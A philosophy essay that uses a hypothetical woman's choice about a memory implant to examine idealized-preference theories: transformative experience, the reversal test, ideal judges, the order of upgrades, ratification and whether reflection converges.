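In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. A painless bite would give you new senses, great strength and endless life, but you would have to drink blood and avoid the sun. Your friends, who used to be much like you, have all accepted. They love it and would never go back, and they tell you that no mere human can understand what it is like.

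Their praise has the same weakness as the implanted Mara's. It may show that being a vampire is wonderful, or only that vampires enjoy being vampires. You can't check by imagining life as a vampire, because only the experience can give you the knowledge you need. The experience would also change the standards by which you judged it. Paul therefore asks whether you should care most about your current preferences or the ones you would have afterwards. She suggests basing the decision on whether you want to discover what the new life, and the new you, would be like.

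Blackford thinks we probably have no alternative to choosing by our present values. He doubts that any values have authority over us regardless of what we care about, and he doesn't see why values we merely expect to acquire should have it either. Agar uses present values to argue for refusal, but Blackford observes that people's present values usually include some openness to change, including change in the values themselves.

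Blackford notes that people become parents, train as doctors, join the army or set out to become experts on classical music, knowing that they will care about different things as a result. Children generally want to grow up, though they dimly sense that adults have other priorities. Blackford doesn't believe that everyone values keeping their present values. If everyone did, all these choices would be mistakes. He adds that people in many societies may be frustrated by human limits, so someone judging by present human values could easily favour enhancement. For example, he thinks present values give us good reason to want to slow the decline of old age.

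The reply weakens Agar's argument considerably. Agar needs present values to be the right ones to consult and also to count against the change, and whether they count against it will vary from person to person. Mara is open to becoming better read, and even to finding her present tastes naive, but not to becoming someone who can't forgive. Based on her present values, she could therefore accept a smaller implant, or one she could switch off, and still refuse the one on offer.

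Blackford points out that someone who trains as a doctor has met doctors and knows roughly what she is aspiring to, while someone who chose a radical enhancement today would have no role models. He compares her to a young traveller who sets off for Europe to find herself, and he takes this distinction between aspiration and adventure from the philosopher Agnes Callard. If Mara were among the first to have the implant, she would lack even the kind of testimony that the would-be vampire gets from friends. Blackford recommends small steps, with a chance to take stock after each, and Bostrom recommends roughly the same.

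Yudkowsky reaches a similar position from a different example. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. He would rather judge possible futures by his current values, which include a wish for his future self to get what it wants. So if Mara cares about her future self, she has some reason to give weight to the implanted Mara's satisfaction, without letting it decide everything.

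None of this settles how open to change Mara should be. She needs some openness, or she would have rejected the changes that come with growing up, but someone open to any change would have no grounds for resisting the pod aliens. She has to decide using the values she already has, and critics of her refusal will say that those values include an unreasoned liking for whatever she is used to.

### Is the refusal a liking for the familiar?

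People often prefer what they have simply because they have it. In an experiment published in 1989 by the economist Jack Knetsch, some students received a mug and could swap it for a chocolate bar. Others received the chocolate and could swap it for the mug. About nine in ten in each group kept what they had been given, although students who could choose freely split almost evenly.

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this kind of *status quo bias*. If someone thinks that raising some quantity would be bad and that lowering it would also be bad, she believes that the present level is better than any nearby level. That would be a remarkable coincidence unless something explains it, so she needs to say what does. If she can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

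Mara doesn't want a better memory, but she also refuses a harmless pill that would make her forget a tenth more than she does now, because she already forgets birthdays. So she has to explain why her current memory is at the best level, when other people have better or worse memories and not all of them want to swap with her.

She has several possible explanations, and some are good. One is that evolution set human memory at a sensible level, but it did so for people who had far less to remember, and it favoured survival and reproduction over contentment. Another is that changing has drawbacks of its own, including the surgical risk, which should be weighed accurately. Mara can also say that she has built her life around her memory. She has chosen work that suits it, keeps diaries to make up for it, and has friends who are used to being forgiven. Someone whose memory had always been better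 would have built a different life, and might be just as right to want to keep it. Her present level could therefore be best for her without this being a coincidence, though this explanation gives her less reason to refuse a small change than a large one.

Bostrom and Ord's *double reversal test* is meant to separate reasons like these from mere attachment to the familiar. Suppose Mara's recall score is 100. A chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's recall by 40 points for several years, and an implant that adds 40 points would keep hers at 100. She would probably accept the implant. Years later, the chemical is about to clear, and her recall will rise to 140 unless a surgeon removes the implant. Should she have it removed?

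If she would leave it in, she apparently doesn't think 140 is worse than 100, and she has some reason to accept the same 40 points today. If she would have it removed, even if that took a second operation, her refusal looks like a considered view about memory. Mara's recall is still 100 when she answers the second question, because the chemical hasn't yet cleared, so her friend can learn something about enhancement without consulting anyone who has been enhanced.

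However, the test is less conclusive than it looks. In the story, Mara would need an operation to remove the implant, whereas in reality she would need one to get it. She might keep it only to avoid surgery. The friend can fix this by supposing that a doctor could switch the implant off with a button. The test also covers only one particular step, so Mara might happily drift from 100 to 140 but still refuse to remember everything.

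A more basic objection is that preferring what one already has needn't be a bias. G. A. Cohen argued that people can reasonably want to preserve a particular valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. A parent wouldn't trade her child for a more talented one. If Mara values her own way of remembering like this, she can admit that she would have valued a better memory just as much if she had been born with it. The reversal test would still classify her preference as a bias, even though it would be a kind of loyalty. Cohen's view supports refusing only modest improvements, since he never claimed that existing things outweigh every possible gain.

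Bostrom's 2008 essay reports survey answers that show how easily people's present refusals can change. Asked to what age they would like to live, given what they expected old age to be like, only 27% said 100 or more. Later in the same survey, 64% said it would be worth living to 100 or beyond even if they had to watch their diet, exercise, and avoid alcohol and stress. Bostrom suspects that most people who say they don't want a longer healthy life would take a pill that reliably provided one.

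The two questions differed in content as well as wording. The first reminded people of what they expected old age to be like, and the second described habits that most people associate with good health. Some of those who changed their answer may have been correcting their picture of the extra years, which would be more like Mara learning the true surgical risk than like overcoming a bias. Either way, if someone refuses an enhancement under one description, that is weak evidence about how they would respond to a different description of it.

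### Living both lives

If each judge knows only one side properly, it seems natural to imagine a judge who lives both lives in full and then compares them. Sobel examines this proposal in a 1994 article. He starts from the claims that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without prejudice.

In the *serial* version, the judge lives one life after another and remembers each as she goes. If she lived Mara's ordinary life first, she would begin the implanted one knowing how it feels to let a quarrel fade, and might miss it every day. If she lived the implanted life first, she would begin the ordinary one remembering decades of perfect recall, and every forgotten name would seem like a sign that something was wrong with her. The real Mara forgets names without a second thought. Either way,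 the judge would experience the second life differently than Mara would have.

*Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell, 2006) gives an everyday version of the problem. If all of someone's possible lives included 1963, a judge going through them in turn could be shocked by the news of President Kennedy's assassination only in the first.

Sobel's better candidate is the *amnesia* version. The judge lives one life, forgets it completely before living the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. The forgetting works like the ice-cream taster's palate cleanser. Sobel objects that remembering a life all at once, from an outlook shaped by many other lives, may be very unlike living it, so the judge may misjudge the lives she remembers. He also objects that recovering the memories of so many lives might drive her mad.

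A more general complaint, which Murphy quotes from Sobel's article, underlies both. The limits we idealize away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. Mara values forgiveness partly because she and everyone she knows can forget. A judge who cannot forget might know every fact about forgiveness and still have lost what made it matter.

Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, outlines these arguments and picks out the premise that the judge must never make a mistake. He argues that most of the difficulties are no longer compelling without that premise, because any method of moral judgment can err in some strange enough case. He sets aside the madness objection because it treats an idealized judge too much like an ordinary human. One reader of his outline pointed out that some comparisons are easy. If Alice spends a day reading a good book while angry baboons beat Bob,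 nobody needs to live both days to know which was better. Another replied that a few easy cases don't show that we can judge the hard ones.

Mara's friend doesn't need a perfect judge either, so the reply is partly right, but it matters whether the judge's errors are random or consistently biased. If they are random, the friend can imagine many such judges and see what most of them conclude. But if remembering a life with perfect recall always makes ordinary life look drab, every judge will share that bias, and imagining more of them won't correct it.

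Muehlhauser and Williamson avoid amnesia. They point out that Ideal Advisor theories need a clear answer in every case because they try to say what a person's good *is*. Extrapolating someone's volition is a way of *finding out* about her good, and it can be useful without being perfect. On the model they consider, inspired by Bostrom, many versions of Mara each develop along a different path, then vote and trade. Each version lives only one life, so none has to forget anything.

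This avoids the objections to amnesia, but Muehlhauser and Williamson grant that no member of such a parliament could draw on experience to compare her life with all the others. A member may overrate or underrate some aspect of the life she has led. If implanted Maras favour implants and ordinary Maras don't, the outcome depends on how many of each have seats. They also warn that if most paths lead to madness, choosing members at random would produce a parliament of mostly mad members.

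### Can one mind appreciate both?

Sobel's objections concern how a person gathers experience, while Rosati asks whether anyone could use that experience once she had it. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, separates two arguments.

One is that a person may not care what her adviser thinks. A blunt person's adviser needs empathy to understand how much the bluntness hurts her friends. If the blunt person has no empathy herself, she may be unmoved by what her adviser wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself recommends the chocolate pie. Mara could respond the same way to a version of herself that loves remembering everything.

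Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to the related argument that full-information theories tie a person to her current motives and so can't tell her what kind of person to become. He counts a person's ideals among her motives. This reply gives Mara a reason to listen to an adviser who faces the past honestly if she already holds that ideal, but not if her ideal is to let the past go.

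Rosati's other argument is that the adviser can't exist. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy because eating one doesn't change what you like. Choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of complete insensitivity is different, because you have to be a certain sort of person to fully appreciate either one. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

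Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such a person is very hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible. He also notes that the argument applies only to theories on which the adviser knows everything about the options. A theory could instead require her to know everything that the actual person is *capable* of knowing, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept that.

With this change, if Mara can't know what perfect recall is like without the implant, Norlin's adviser couldn't know either. The adviser would have to judge the enhancement without having it. The change would also rule out Bostrom's argument, which depends on posthuman goods that our present faculties can't take in. The definition of "fully informed" would therefore decide which of the two philosophers Mara's friend ends up following.

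Campbell tries to keep the fully acquainted judge without requiring her to have a character. His judge can enter any of a person's possible lives, forget everything else while living it, and repeat it as often as she likes. She then compares the lives two at a time, asking only which felt better from the inside. The better life gets two points and the worse one gets none. If she can't tell, each gets one.

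Suppose Mara's options are the implant, a searchable diary, and no change. The judge can't tell which is better between the implant and the diary, or between the diary and no change, but the implant clearly feels better than no change. The implant then scores 3, the diary 2, and no change 1. The points give a ranking even though the judge couldn't decide two of the three comparisons.

Campbell expects any competent judge to produce the same ranking, because how satisfying a life was is a fact about that life. The judge could be Rosati's chameleon, or perhaps a stranger. If Campbell is right, it no longer matters whether the judge is enhanced. But the judge is then no longer saying what she would want for Mara. Campbell acknowledges this, granting that a person's most satisfying possible life might be that of a serial killer, and that she might not want that life even after learning that it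 was.

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* contains a related proposal to judge a life by how you feel about it while leading it, not by how you would have felt about it from some other life. Both approaches apply the same standard to the implanted Mara and the ordinary Mara. They would also apply it to a contented pod alien, and rank the alien above both Maras if it felt good enough. Someone who thinks satisfaction is all that matters can accept this, but Mara's reasons for refusing were never only about how she would feel.

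### What happens when the memories return

Amnesia makes the order irrelevant while the judge is living the lives. If nothing carries over from one to the next, the implanted life feels the same whether it comes first or last. Whether the order matters afterwards depends on how she gets her memories back.

If her memories return one life at a time, the first life she recalls can become the standard for the others. Using the earlier figures, a judge who counts departures from that life as losses will prefer the implant by 12 if she recalls the implanted life first, but will prefer to stay ordinary by 6 if she recalls the ordinary life first. The order of recall reverses her verdict even though the amnesia was complete and the lives she compares are the same in both cases.

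Restoring everything at once would avoid this, but she would still wake with a particular outlook. If it is the outlook of the last life she lived, the order of the lives still matters. Campbell has her wake each time as herself, like a dreamer who remembers the dream vividly but knows it was a dream. The order may then not matter, but the outlook she wakes with still does. An unenhanced Mara may be appalled by the implanted life when she wakes from it, while an enhanced Mara may pity the ordinary one.

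Campbell considers a judge who is insensitive whenever she is awake, an example he adapts from Rosati. He thinks that living so many other lives would gradually make her less insensitive. That is plausible, but if living the lives changes the judge, she will be a somewhat different person after the tenth life than after the first, and the order can matter again. She could wait until the end and compare all the lives afresh. This would help if she finished with the same outlook whatever order she had lived them in, but a person's upgrades may not meet that condition.

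She would also need an extraordinary memory, because a judge with an ordinary one couldn't hold two whole lives in mind well enough to compare them. Campbell notes that people remember the peaks and endings of long experiences and lose much of the rest, so he gives his judge the ability to recall accurately how each moment felt. This assumption is convenient and harmless for most questions, but in Mara's case it amounts to giving the judge the implant, or something stronger. With perfect recall, the judge would remember every moment of Mara's ordinary life, including the thousands of small slights that Mara had been able to forget while living it.

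## Can one route be singled out as the right one?

If Mara's friend had a rule for choosing one route, he would not have to choose between the imagined Maras that different routes produce. A small example helps to compare several such rules. As before, Mara's worry about the implant is 8, better recall adds 4, and emotional regulation halves whatever worry she has at the time. Suppose also that 3 of the original 8 comes from her mistake about the surgical risk, and that learning the correct figures removes whatever remains of that part. The implant's benefit is now 6, slightly less than before, so the decision is close.

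| Order of upgrades | Final worry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, recall, regulation | (8 − 3 + 4) ÷ 2 = 4.5 | Accept |
| Recall, facts, regulation | (8 + 4 − 3) ÷ 2 = 4.5 | Accept |
| Recall, regulation, facts | (8 + 4) ÷ 2 − 1.5 = 4.5 | Accept |
| Facts, regulation, recall | (8 − 3) ÷ 2 + 4 = 6.5 | Refuse |
| Regulation, facts, recall | 8 ÷ 2 − 1.5 + 4 = 6.5 | Refuse |
| Regulation, recall, facts | 8 ÷ 2 + 4 − 1.5 = 6.5 | Refuse |

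The facts remove only 1.5 when they come after regulation, because regulation has already halved the mistaken fear along with the rest.

### Information first

Facts are the obvious place to start. Telling Fred where the diamond is doesn't change what he wants, and telling Mara the true complication rate wouldn't change what she cares about. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith adds that someone with full information has all the information the world can give her. If she still hesitates, it can't be because she might learn something new. He finds full information the most compelling candidate for a procedure that doesn't depend on the person's own attitudes, though he has several doubts about it.

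In the table, two orders start with the facts, and they give opposite verdicts. Wherever the facts come, Mara accepts if recall precedes regulation and refuses if it doesn't. An upgrade that only removes errors can often do so at any stage. The usual argument for putting information first, that it leaves values alone, is therefore also a reason to think that its timing hardly matters, as long as Mara gets the facts at some point. Timing becomes important when information does more than correct errors.

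Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. Should your idealized self read it? You might regard the book as brainwashing or as revealing a more compelling way to live, and you already know that you would hold the second view after reading it.

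For Mara, the book might be a novel about a widow who remembers every day of her marriage. It never mentions surgery, but most readers finish it feeling that forgetting the dead betrays them a little. Mara would finish it wanting the implant. The friend can't use "information first" to decide whether she should read it. If he includes it, information no longer leaves her values unchanged, but to exclude it he needs a reason that doesn't assume her present attitude to forgetting is right.

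Carlsmith considers a test, which came out of a discussion with the researcher Carl Shulman, under which a method of persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, as with an orator who could convince you of anything. But people also grow attached to whichever town and family they are born into, and few of them regard this as brainwashing. The egoist novel might still pass the test, because its content could be what converts people.

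The friend could try a narrower test by asking Mara beforehand how she would respond if a given fact turned out to be true. She can say today that she would worry less if the operation harmed only one patient in two thousand, and more if surgeons could never remove the implant, but she wouldn't say today that she should have the implant if a novel made her ashamed of forgetting. Facts that pass this test correct her by her own standards. But the test excludes anything whose importance she can't see until she has learned it, including some of the books that change people for the better.

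### Character before intellect

Another proposal is to improve a person's character before her intellect. The best-known argument for this order is about real enhancement. Persson and Savulescu first made it in 2008 and restate it in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011). They argue that it is easier to cause great harm than to do equal good. A driver could kill several people on almost any day by steering into a crowd, but most drivers never have a chance to save that many. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, which puts weapons of mass destruction within reach of more people, and in a large population a few of them will want to use such weapons. They conclude that faster progress is worse in one respect until there are effective ways to improve people morally, especially in altruism and their sense of justice.

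Persson and Savulescu argue that moral enhancement is urgent. They don't conclude that everyone should put cognitive enhancement on hold, since scientists may need it to discover methods of moral enhancement.

Almost none of this applies to an imagined self. However clever the friend makes Mara in his head, she can't release a virus. If one of his routes goes badly, he can abandon it and try another. Persson and Savulescu compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if almost any one card is missing. A route might be similarly fragile, because one bad step could spoil all the later ones. But that is a reason to take care over every step, not to start with character.

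An argument about individuals carries over better. *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* proposes that certain kinds of cognitive enhancement would make people do more for others if they already have some wish to help and, preferably, if their self-interest has been reduced first, so that their greater ability serves better motives. Similarly, if Mara becomes a better reasoner while she is still terrified of surgery, she may use her new skill to defend the terror. This is a reason to calm her before improving her reasoning. In the table, however, every order that starts with regulation ends in refusal, because the memories of old losses arrive after the calming is over.

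It may not be possible to separate character from intellect well enough to enhance one before the other. Harris argues in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that moral enhancement must largely consist of cognitive enhancement. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, imagine Derek, who memorizes sports statistics until his relationships suffer and he can't make sensible everyday decisions. Derek knows more facts than most people, but his mind isn't flourishing because he lacks practical wisdom. Carter and Gordon count wisdom as both a cognitive and a moral good, so anyone who aims at real cognitive improvement is already aiming partly at moral improvement. Pavarini, McKeown and Singh (2018), in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, add that a longer attention span can improve moral behaviour, and that social and moral interaction can sharpen cognitive skills.

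The order still has some meaning. Some upgrades are independent of each other. Mara can take a drug that slows her pulse without learning anything about surgery, and learning the complication rate won't make her kinder. But if the friend wants her to be fairer to her sister, she will have to remember what her sister said and follow her sister's reasons, so he can't complete that change before he starts on her memory and reasoning.

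Even for real enhancement, some philosophers who share the worry about public danger don't insist that everyone's moral enhancement come before any cognitive enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, describe a "spinning wheel of delays", in which society postpones cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready, but needs cognitively enhanced scientists to develop moral enhancement. They would therefore cognitively enhance those scientists first. Once safe moral enhancement existed, anyone else who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to accept moral enhancement as a condition.

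The friend only has to imagine a better Mara, but he faces a similar circular problem. He has to know what a better character would be before he can give her one, and finding out may require the knowledge and reasoning he had planned to add later. The proposal is most convincing as modest advice to let a panic pass before asking someone to think.

### Small steps, each with approval

The friend could instead move in small steps, continuing only if Mara approves. *Ratification* is approval of a step by the self before it, the self after it, or both. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano suggests "taking little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". The early steps would fix whatever is most obviously wrong, such as constant emergencies that leave no time to think. The improved self could then judge better than the original how to continue. For Mara, the early steps might be a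 good night's sleep, the right figures and a long talk with a surgeon, all of which she would welcome today.

Christiano expects this simple version to lose its value after a few steps, once the obvious repairs are made and it becomes hard to tell which changes are improvements. Ratification has another weakness over a long chain of steps. Suppose Mara's attachment to letting things go is 10, and each Mara is willing to become one point less attached, but not two. Today's Mara approves of moving to 9, the Mara at 9 approves of moving to 8, and so on. After seven steps she is at 3, and if she accepts the implant only below 4, her verdict has changed. Each Mara approved of the next, but today's Mara would have objected to every one after the Mara at 9.

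One remedy is to let today's Mara judge the end of the chain as well as the first step. Yudkowsky discusses a similar check for humanity, in which a "Last Judge" looks at the extrapolated outcome and answers only yes or no. He also asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. He thinks that if Americans in 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolishing slavery was a good idea if it led there. A veto in 1800 could have blocked changes that were plainly improvements. So an objection from today's Mara doesn't prove that the chain went wrong, but it does mean the friend can't present the final verdict as one she has already agreed to.

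Small steps may also be less safe than they look. In another essay on upgrading human brains, Yudkowsky argues that evolution fitted each part of the brain to the other parts as they are. His main example is Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which the back of the cortex is smaller than usual while the frontal lobes are largely spared. People with the syndrome often speak fluently but struggle with simple problems about shapes, and as children they lack the normal fear of strangers. One explanation, which Yudkowsky takes from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, is that signals from the frontal lobes dominate because competing signals are weaker. If so, changing the relative strength of one part can change whom a person trusts and what she pays attention to.

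An upgrade that works well alone might therefore fail in combination with others. Yudkowsky wonders whether a sixth change would reveal that the first five had used up all the brain's tolerance for change. He also warns that a person's goals could shift gradually, without her noticing, as her emotional balance changed. This is a problem for ratification, because the Mara who approves the sixth step has a brain that the first five have changed. Ordinary life shifts people's goals too, and most people don't mind, but their contentment afterwards is weak evidence that the change was an improvement.

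The friend could reply that he is only imagining the upgrades, so he can assume that nothing goes wrong. He would then be guessing at the opinion of a mind he invented, which perhaps no series of changes to Mara's brain could produce, rather than predicting what would happen to her.

Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable AI could upgrade one part of a mind while adjusting everything that depends on it. This suggests a better use for small steps, which is to alternate between upgrades. Suppose the friend has given Mara the facts, leaving her worry at 5. He divides recall and regulation into *n* equal steps each and takes them in turn. The gap between starting with recall and starting with regulation is then:

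gap in final worry = 2/*n*

With one step of each, Mara's worry ends at 4.5 or 6.5, depending on which upgrade comes first. With ten alternating steps of each, every recall step adds 0.4 to her worry and every regulation step removes about 6.7% of it. Her worry then ends at about 5.3 or 5.5, and she accepts in either case.

Alternating has almost removed the dependence on order, but small steps aren't enough by themselves. If the friend takes ten recall steps in a row and then ten regulation steps, Mara still ends at 4.5. He needs a reason to alternate evenly, beyond the convenience of getting one answer. He could point out that people ordinarily come to remember more of life and learn to cope with it during the same years. This is a fair reason to distrust routes that finish one large upgrade before starting another, though it doesn't tell him exactly how much of each to add at a time.

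### The order Mara would choose

If the aim is to find out what Mara wants, perhaps she should choose the order. Yudkowsky's formula includes the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Under this clause, the procedure checks whether Fred wants a particular desire to count before it works out what his extrapolated self would want.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, give a reason to consult the person about this. Wanting to be guided by a fully informed and reflective self is a preference about one's preferences, and some people may feel that their true preferences emerge when they are more emotional. People also care about how their preferences form. Mara might be glad to become calmer through practice and angry to learn that someone had produced the same calm with subliminal messages.

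Suppose Mara asks for the facts first, then the memories, then the calm, because she thinks calming down before facing the past would be cheating. In the table this order leads her to accept, so following her own rule reverses her refusal. She might find that persuasive, or, if her friend tells her in advance where the order leads, she might choose a different one. Carlsmith thinks such second thoughts can be legitimate. Someone who learns that her favourite method of reflection would make her give up a cherished value can count that against the method. But if Mara changes the order whenever she dislikes the result, her choice of order no longer tests her refusal.

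Mara may also have no settled preference about the order. Carlsmith suspects that the procedure a person would set up could depend on the weather, breakfast, or which books they had read. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak preference about one's preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. A slight preference for recall before calm seems a poor reason to set aside a refusal Mara feels deeply about.

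Mara's choice could be a bad one, as when someone chooses to shut down inquiry for good. Asking what a wiser Mara would choose instead leads to a regress, because the friend first needs a route to the wiser Mara, and if he asks a still wiser Mara about that, he needs a route to her as well. Carlsmith compares this to telling people who can't agree on how to vote that they should use the best voting procedure to decide.

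The friend might try to stop the regress by looking for a route that the Mara at the end would choose again. Carlsmith argues that this test is too easy to pass. If someone brainwashed you into caring only about making paperclips, you could well look back on the brainwashing as enlightenment, since it led you to pursue paperclips.

Both kinds of Mara in the table could pass this test, because each is pleased with the route that produced her. The one who recovered her memories first and then accepted the implant may believe she came to terms with everything she had lost. The one who was calm first and then refused may believe the other Mara numbed her grief before she had paid attention to it.

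The test does exclude some routes, such as one where a salesman pressures Mara for months and she later resents it. It becomes stricter if the friend also requires approval in advance. Reading the egoist novel fails this stricter test because the altruist objects to it, even though the egoist would be glad to have read it. But some good changes fail too, since a child may refuse piano lessons and be grateful for them at thirty.

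Yudkowsky describes a thought experiment that could help Mara choose a procedure without choosing it for its verdict. He imagines terrorists who are programming a powerful AI and are honest enough to worry about their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give to a programmer whose values they considered wicked. Telling him to adopt their values would be useless, so they look for advice general enough to rescue someone from errors he can't see, and then follow it themselves.

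Mara could imagine a cousin who is much too keen on the implant. She might tell the cousin to check the figures, wait for the excitement to fade, and then remember the gadgets the cousin has bought and never used. If this is good advice for someone who is too enthusiastic, it should also be good advice for someone who is too afraid. Taken literally as a sequence, the advice is facts, regulation, recall. That order leads Mara to refuse, whereas the order she chose for herself led her to accept. The exercise has shown her that she applies different standards to her cousin's feelings and her own, but it hasn't singled out one route.

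### Do the routes agree anyway?

The friend wouldn't need to choose a route if every route led to the same verdict. In the table, all six orders lead to acceptance if the implant's benefit is above 6.5 and to refusal if it is below 4.5. The verdict depends on the order only between those values, and he may hope that few real decisions are so close.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, asks a related question about whole societies, namely whether people would agree about what is good if they could reflect under good conditions. They might, because many apparent moral disagreements are really about facts, or come from slips in reasoning that people would admit once they were pointed out. Very capable AI advisers could help remove both. The essay also quotes Bostrom's suggestion that human philosophers may be like dogs walking on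 their hind legs, barely able to do it at all. If so, old disputes may persist because they are too hard for human brains, and better minds could settle them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are nevertheless sceptical. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will end up close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that reflection may be partly a random walk of this kind, and that people agree as much as they do now because they have hardly begun to reflect. Their essay is about different people, but the comparison fits Mara better, because all her routes start from exactly the same place.

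Convergence depends less on how long Mara reflects than on whether anything pulls her back when she strays, as a simple model shows. If two walkers each take *n* one-metre steps in random directions, the typical distance between them is √(2*n*) metres, or about 14 metres after 100 steps and 141 metres after 10,000. If something also pulls each walker a tenth of the way back towards a common point after every step, the typical distance stays below about 3 metres, however long they walk.

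Facts can bring the routes to the same answer. The complication rate is the same on every route, and any Mara who gets it wrong can discover her mistake. It is harder to find anything that would do the same for her attachment to forgetting. If the implant is good for her only because her extrapolated self would want it, there is no separate truth about its value for the routes to converge on. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, points out that someone who doubts that there are objective values can read "the correct view" as the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. But, as Forethought's essay argues, that process then has to be specified, including how much weight intuitions get against simple principles, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far a person may move from their starting views. These are among the choices the friend hoped convergence would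 spare him.

The sceptical argument is weaker for Mara than for the future of humanity. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that achieving a future with most of the value it could have requires very precise agreement. Even two classical utilitarians, they argue, might want quite different futures because they disagree about which experiences are best. The friend needs only a yes or a no, which requires less agreement. Carlsmith similarly says that a person's idealized selves could differ widely and still agree on some things, since hardly any of them would devote themselves to eating bricks. Idealized versions of Mara who disagree about most of philosophy could all refuse an implant that injures one patient in three.

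Enhancement is still a harder case than bricks. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to diverge more once technology lets them change their own natures, and an implanted Mara and an ordinary one may each favour the life they have. Yudkowsky writes that different starting definitions of a person's volition "may fall into different self-consistent attractors", or may all converge on essentially the same endpoint. An attractor is a state that a process settles into and then stays in. Processes with different starting points can settle into different attractors, and running them longer won't bring them together. A Mara who has come to accept forgetting and a Mara who has come to accept remembering might both be stable in this way. Newman's lemma would rule out a second endpoint, but the friend can't show that its conditions hold for a person.

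If there are several good endpoints, Yudkowsky would look for one that is clearly best. If there isn't one, he doesn't mind which endpoint people reach, as long as it is a nice place to live. Mara could take the same view if she would be happy either way, but then she would not have singled out one route as right.

Agreement between routes can also arise for bad reasons. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this case to show that pressure to conform can make people's beliefs converge. If the friend imagines every Mara spending fifty years among people with implants, the Maras may all accept one to fit in. Carlsmith raises the stranger possibility of an idea that captures every version of a person on the way to full information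 and is still, in some sense, wrong. Agreement is therefore better evidence when the routes have little in common. The friend would learn more from one Mara who read widely alone and another who talked mostly to her sister than from ten who all joined the same club.

### Which routes remain

Of the friend's 64 routes, 15 never give Mara the facts, and he can drop those with little argument. Requiring that knowledge come first would leave him only 16, but he has no good reason to require it when the facts merely correct errors. He can use ratification to remove more, including any route that Mara would reject both before and after taking it. He can also set aside routes that require her to think while panicking, and be wary of those that complete one enormous change before starting the next. Convergence removes no routes, but it makes the choice among the remaining ones unimportant whenever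 the decision isn't close.

When the decision is close, two of the orders in the table remain hard to choose between. Both begin with the facts, but in the first Mara faces her old losses before becoming calm, and in the second she becomes calm first. She could approve of either order beforehand and be satisfied with either afterwards. She would choose the first for herself and recommend the second to her cousin. With a benefit of 6, the two orders still lead to opposite answers.

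## What disagreement between routes implies for a person's real preference

Mara's friend hoped that her extrapolated self would tell him what she really wants. If several acceptable routes remain and they disagree, he has to decide what their disagreement implies about her real preference. In the earlier example of five routes, better recall adds to Mara's worry and emotional regulation halves it. Suppose that she has already heard the true surgical risk and accepts it, that her remaining worry is 8, and that the implant's benefit is again 7.

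| Route | Benefit minus final worry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No upgrade | −1 | Refuse |
| Recall alone | −5 | Refuse |
| Regulation alone | +3 | Accept |
| Regulation, then recall | −1 | Refuse |
| Recall, then regulation | +1 | Accept |

Only the last two routes are complete, in the sense that Mara receives both upgrades.

### Unknown, indeterminate or absent

Mara may have a real preference that her friend hasn't found. Or the facts about her may not settle what she really wants, just as the facts about a man's hair may not settle whether he is bald. Or she may have no preference beyond her present refusal, in which case the imagined Maras are just other people who want other things. In all three cases the friend would say he can't tell what Mara really wants, but further investigation could find the answer only in the first.

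Mara's real preference can be unknown only if something determines it regardless of which route the friend takes. *On the limits of idealized values* describes a robot called Clippy, whose design has a slot where the programmers have written "maximize paperclips". Anyone who read the slot would know what Clippy values, and could make Clippy more intelligent while checking that the slot's contents stayed the same. If Mara had a slot like this, the friend could find out which imagined Mara had drifted away from it. Carlsmith assumes that people don't have one, and that their beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together.

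An objective truth about what is valuable could also determine the answer. Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers the view that people's values change only because their opinions about objective value change. The two complete Maras would then disagree about a fact, like two surveyors with different estimates of a mountain's height. But on this view, someone who expects her values to change should already have adjusted them, as she would adjust a forecast that she expected to revise. That would make Pettigrew's character Erik irrational, because he would love a trip to a white-knuckle theme park now but probably won't enjoy one at ninety. Pettigrew finds this conclusion unacceptable.

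The friend could still find evidence that Mara's preference is unknown. Perhaps the Mara who became calm before her memories returned refuses because she thinks the fresh pain will never fade. If she would accept after learning that such pain usually fades, the disagreement came from a mistake, and it would be natural to say that the friend had found her real preference.

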